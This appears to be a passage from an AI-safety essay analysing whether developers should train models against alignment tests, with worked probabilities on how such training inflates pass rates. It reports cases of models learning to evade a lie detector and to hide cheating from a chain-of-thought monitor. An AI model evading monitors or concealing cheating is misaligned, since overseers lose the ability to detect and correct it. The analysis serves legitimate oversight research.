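The other option is to add a term to the training loss that penalises failing the test. If every failing model has a close variant that passes, training may produce that variant without changing the model's goals. All 1,000 models would then pass, but only 10 per cent of them would be aligned.

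Many cases lie between these two. Let f be the fraction of failing models that the developer can adjust to pass without changing whether they are aligned. The 10 aligned and 810 misaligned failures then contribute 10f and 810f more passes, so the share of passing models that are aligned is

(90 + 10f)/(180 + 820f)

| f | Aligned share of passing models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
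| 1 | 10% |

Adjusting a tenth of the failures removes more than a third of the test's benefit, because misaligned failures far outnumber misaligned passes.

### Where penalty tuning falls

If a developer tuned penalties by hypergradient on such a test, f would depend mainly on how many penalties there were. For a given training idea, changing a single λ produces one line of models, and tuning can rescue a failing model only if another model on that line passes. With a separate penalty for each of millions of weights, tuning comes close to training the weights directly, and f could approach 1. The gradient itself matters less, because with one λ a fine grid would find the same passing models.

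Tuning a single λ can still be unsafe. Suppose that after a failure the developer tries other values of λ instead of a new training idea, and that each value gives a misaligned model an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. After seven more values, about half of the misaligned models that first failed would have passed, and only 16 per cent of passing models would be aligned. The real effect should be smaller, because neighbouring values of λ usually produce similar models. No published experiment seems to have measured f for penalty tuning.

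### When training on the test is better

The calculation assumes that adjusting a model to pass never makes it aligned, but training against a test can also teach the behaviour the test is meant to detect. If f is 1 and training aligns a share g of the misaligned models that fail, the aligned share of all models is 10 per cent plus 81 per cent of g. This exceeds the 50 per cent from rejection once g is above about 49 per cent.

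Training can also cost less than rejection. Only 18 per cent of models pass without such training, so rejection takes between five and six full training runs on average. A developer who has the budget for only one run, and would deploy the model either way, benefits from any g above zero. But every model then passes the test, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the training worked.

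*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation. It points out that developers already train on proxies when they reward answers that look good to a human or AI judge. It also describes how the research organisation FAR trained models against a lie detector that read their activations. When FAR used reinforcement learning and the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. They lied less than 25 per cent of the time if the detector caught more than about 80 per cent, or if a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest starting model.

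The strength of the KL penalty, β, can therefore determine whether training produces honesty or evasion. It would be a mistake to choose β by the training reward, which includes the detector's output, because lowering β never reduces that reward, as with reward over-optimisation. Tuning would therefore remove the penalty that keeps the model honest.

Detection also depends on what the detector can observe. OpenAI trained a coding model against a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. Josh Levy, commenting on the experiment, noted that the monitor had no access to the model's actions, which may have made it easier for the model to hide its cheating than to stop.

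The disagreement is partly about whether a trustworthy detector would remain after training. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on a model's internals. He suggests developers could train against a fixed probe and then fit a new one for evaluation. He is more worried about refitting the training probe every hundred steps or so, because the model might then lose any representation that a probe could read. Bronson Schoen replied that a held-out detector is essential, and that AI companies might adopt a technique without checking that they still had one.

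The reserved detector has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. Suppose that, after training against the first test, only 10 per cent of the models that pass it are aligned. A second test of equal accuracy would raise this share to 50 per cent if its errors were independent of the training. If it missed the same misaligned models as the first test, it would not raise the share at all.

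### Ideas that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's figure of 50 per cent also depends on the assumption that each training idea has a separate chance of working. In practice, the same researchers develop many of the ideas and apply them to similar models, so the ideas may share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass in both cases, so the chance that the model is aligned is still 10 per cent.

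Partial dependence has a smaller effect. Suppose there is an equal chance that a fifth of the ideas work and that none do. On average, 10 per cent of ideas still work, but if failures are rejected until one model passes, that model has a 35 per cent chance of being aligned instead of 50 per cent.

When ideas succeed or fail together, the number of failures before the first pass is also evidence about whether the passing model is aligned. In the extreme case, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If one model failed before it, the chance is 10 per cent, and if two failed, it is about 1 per cent. A developer who reports the passing model should therefore also report how many failed before it.
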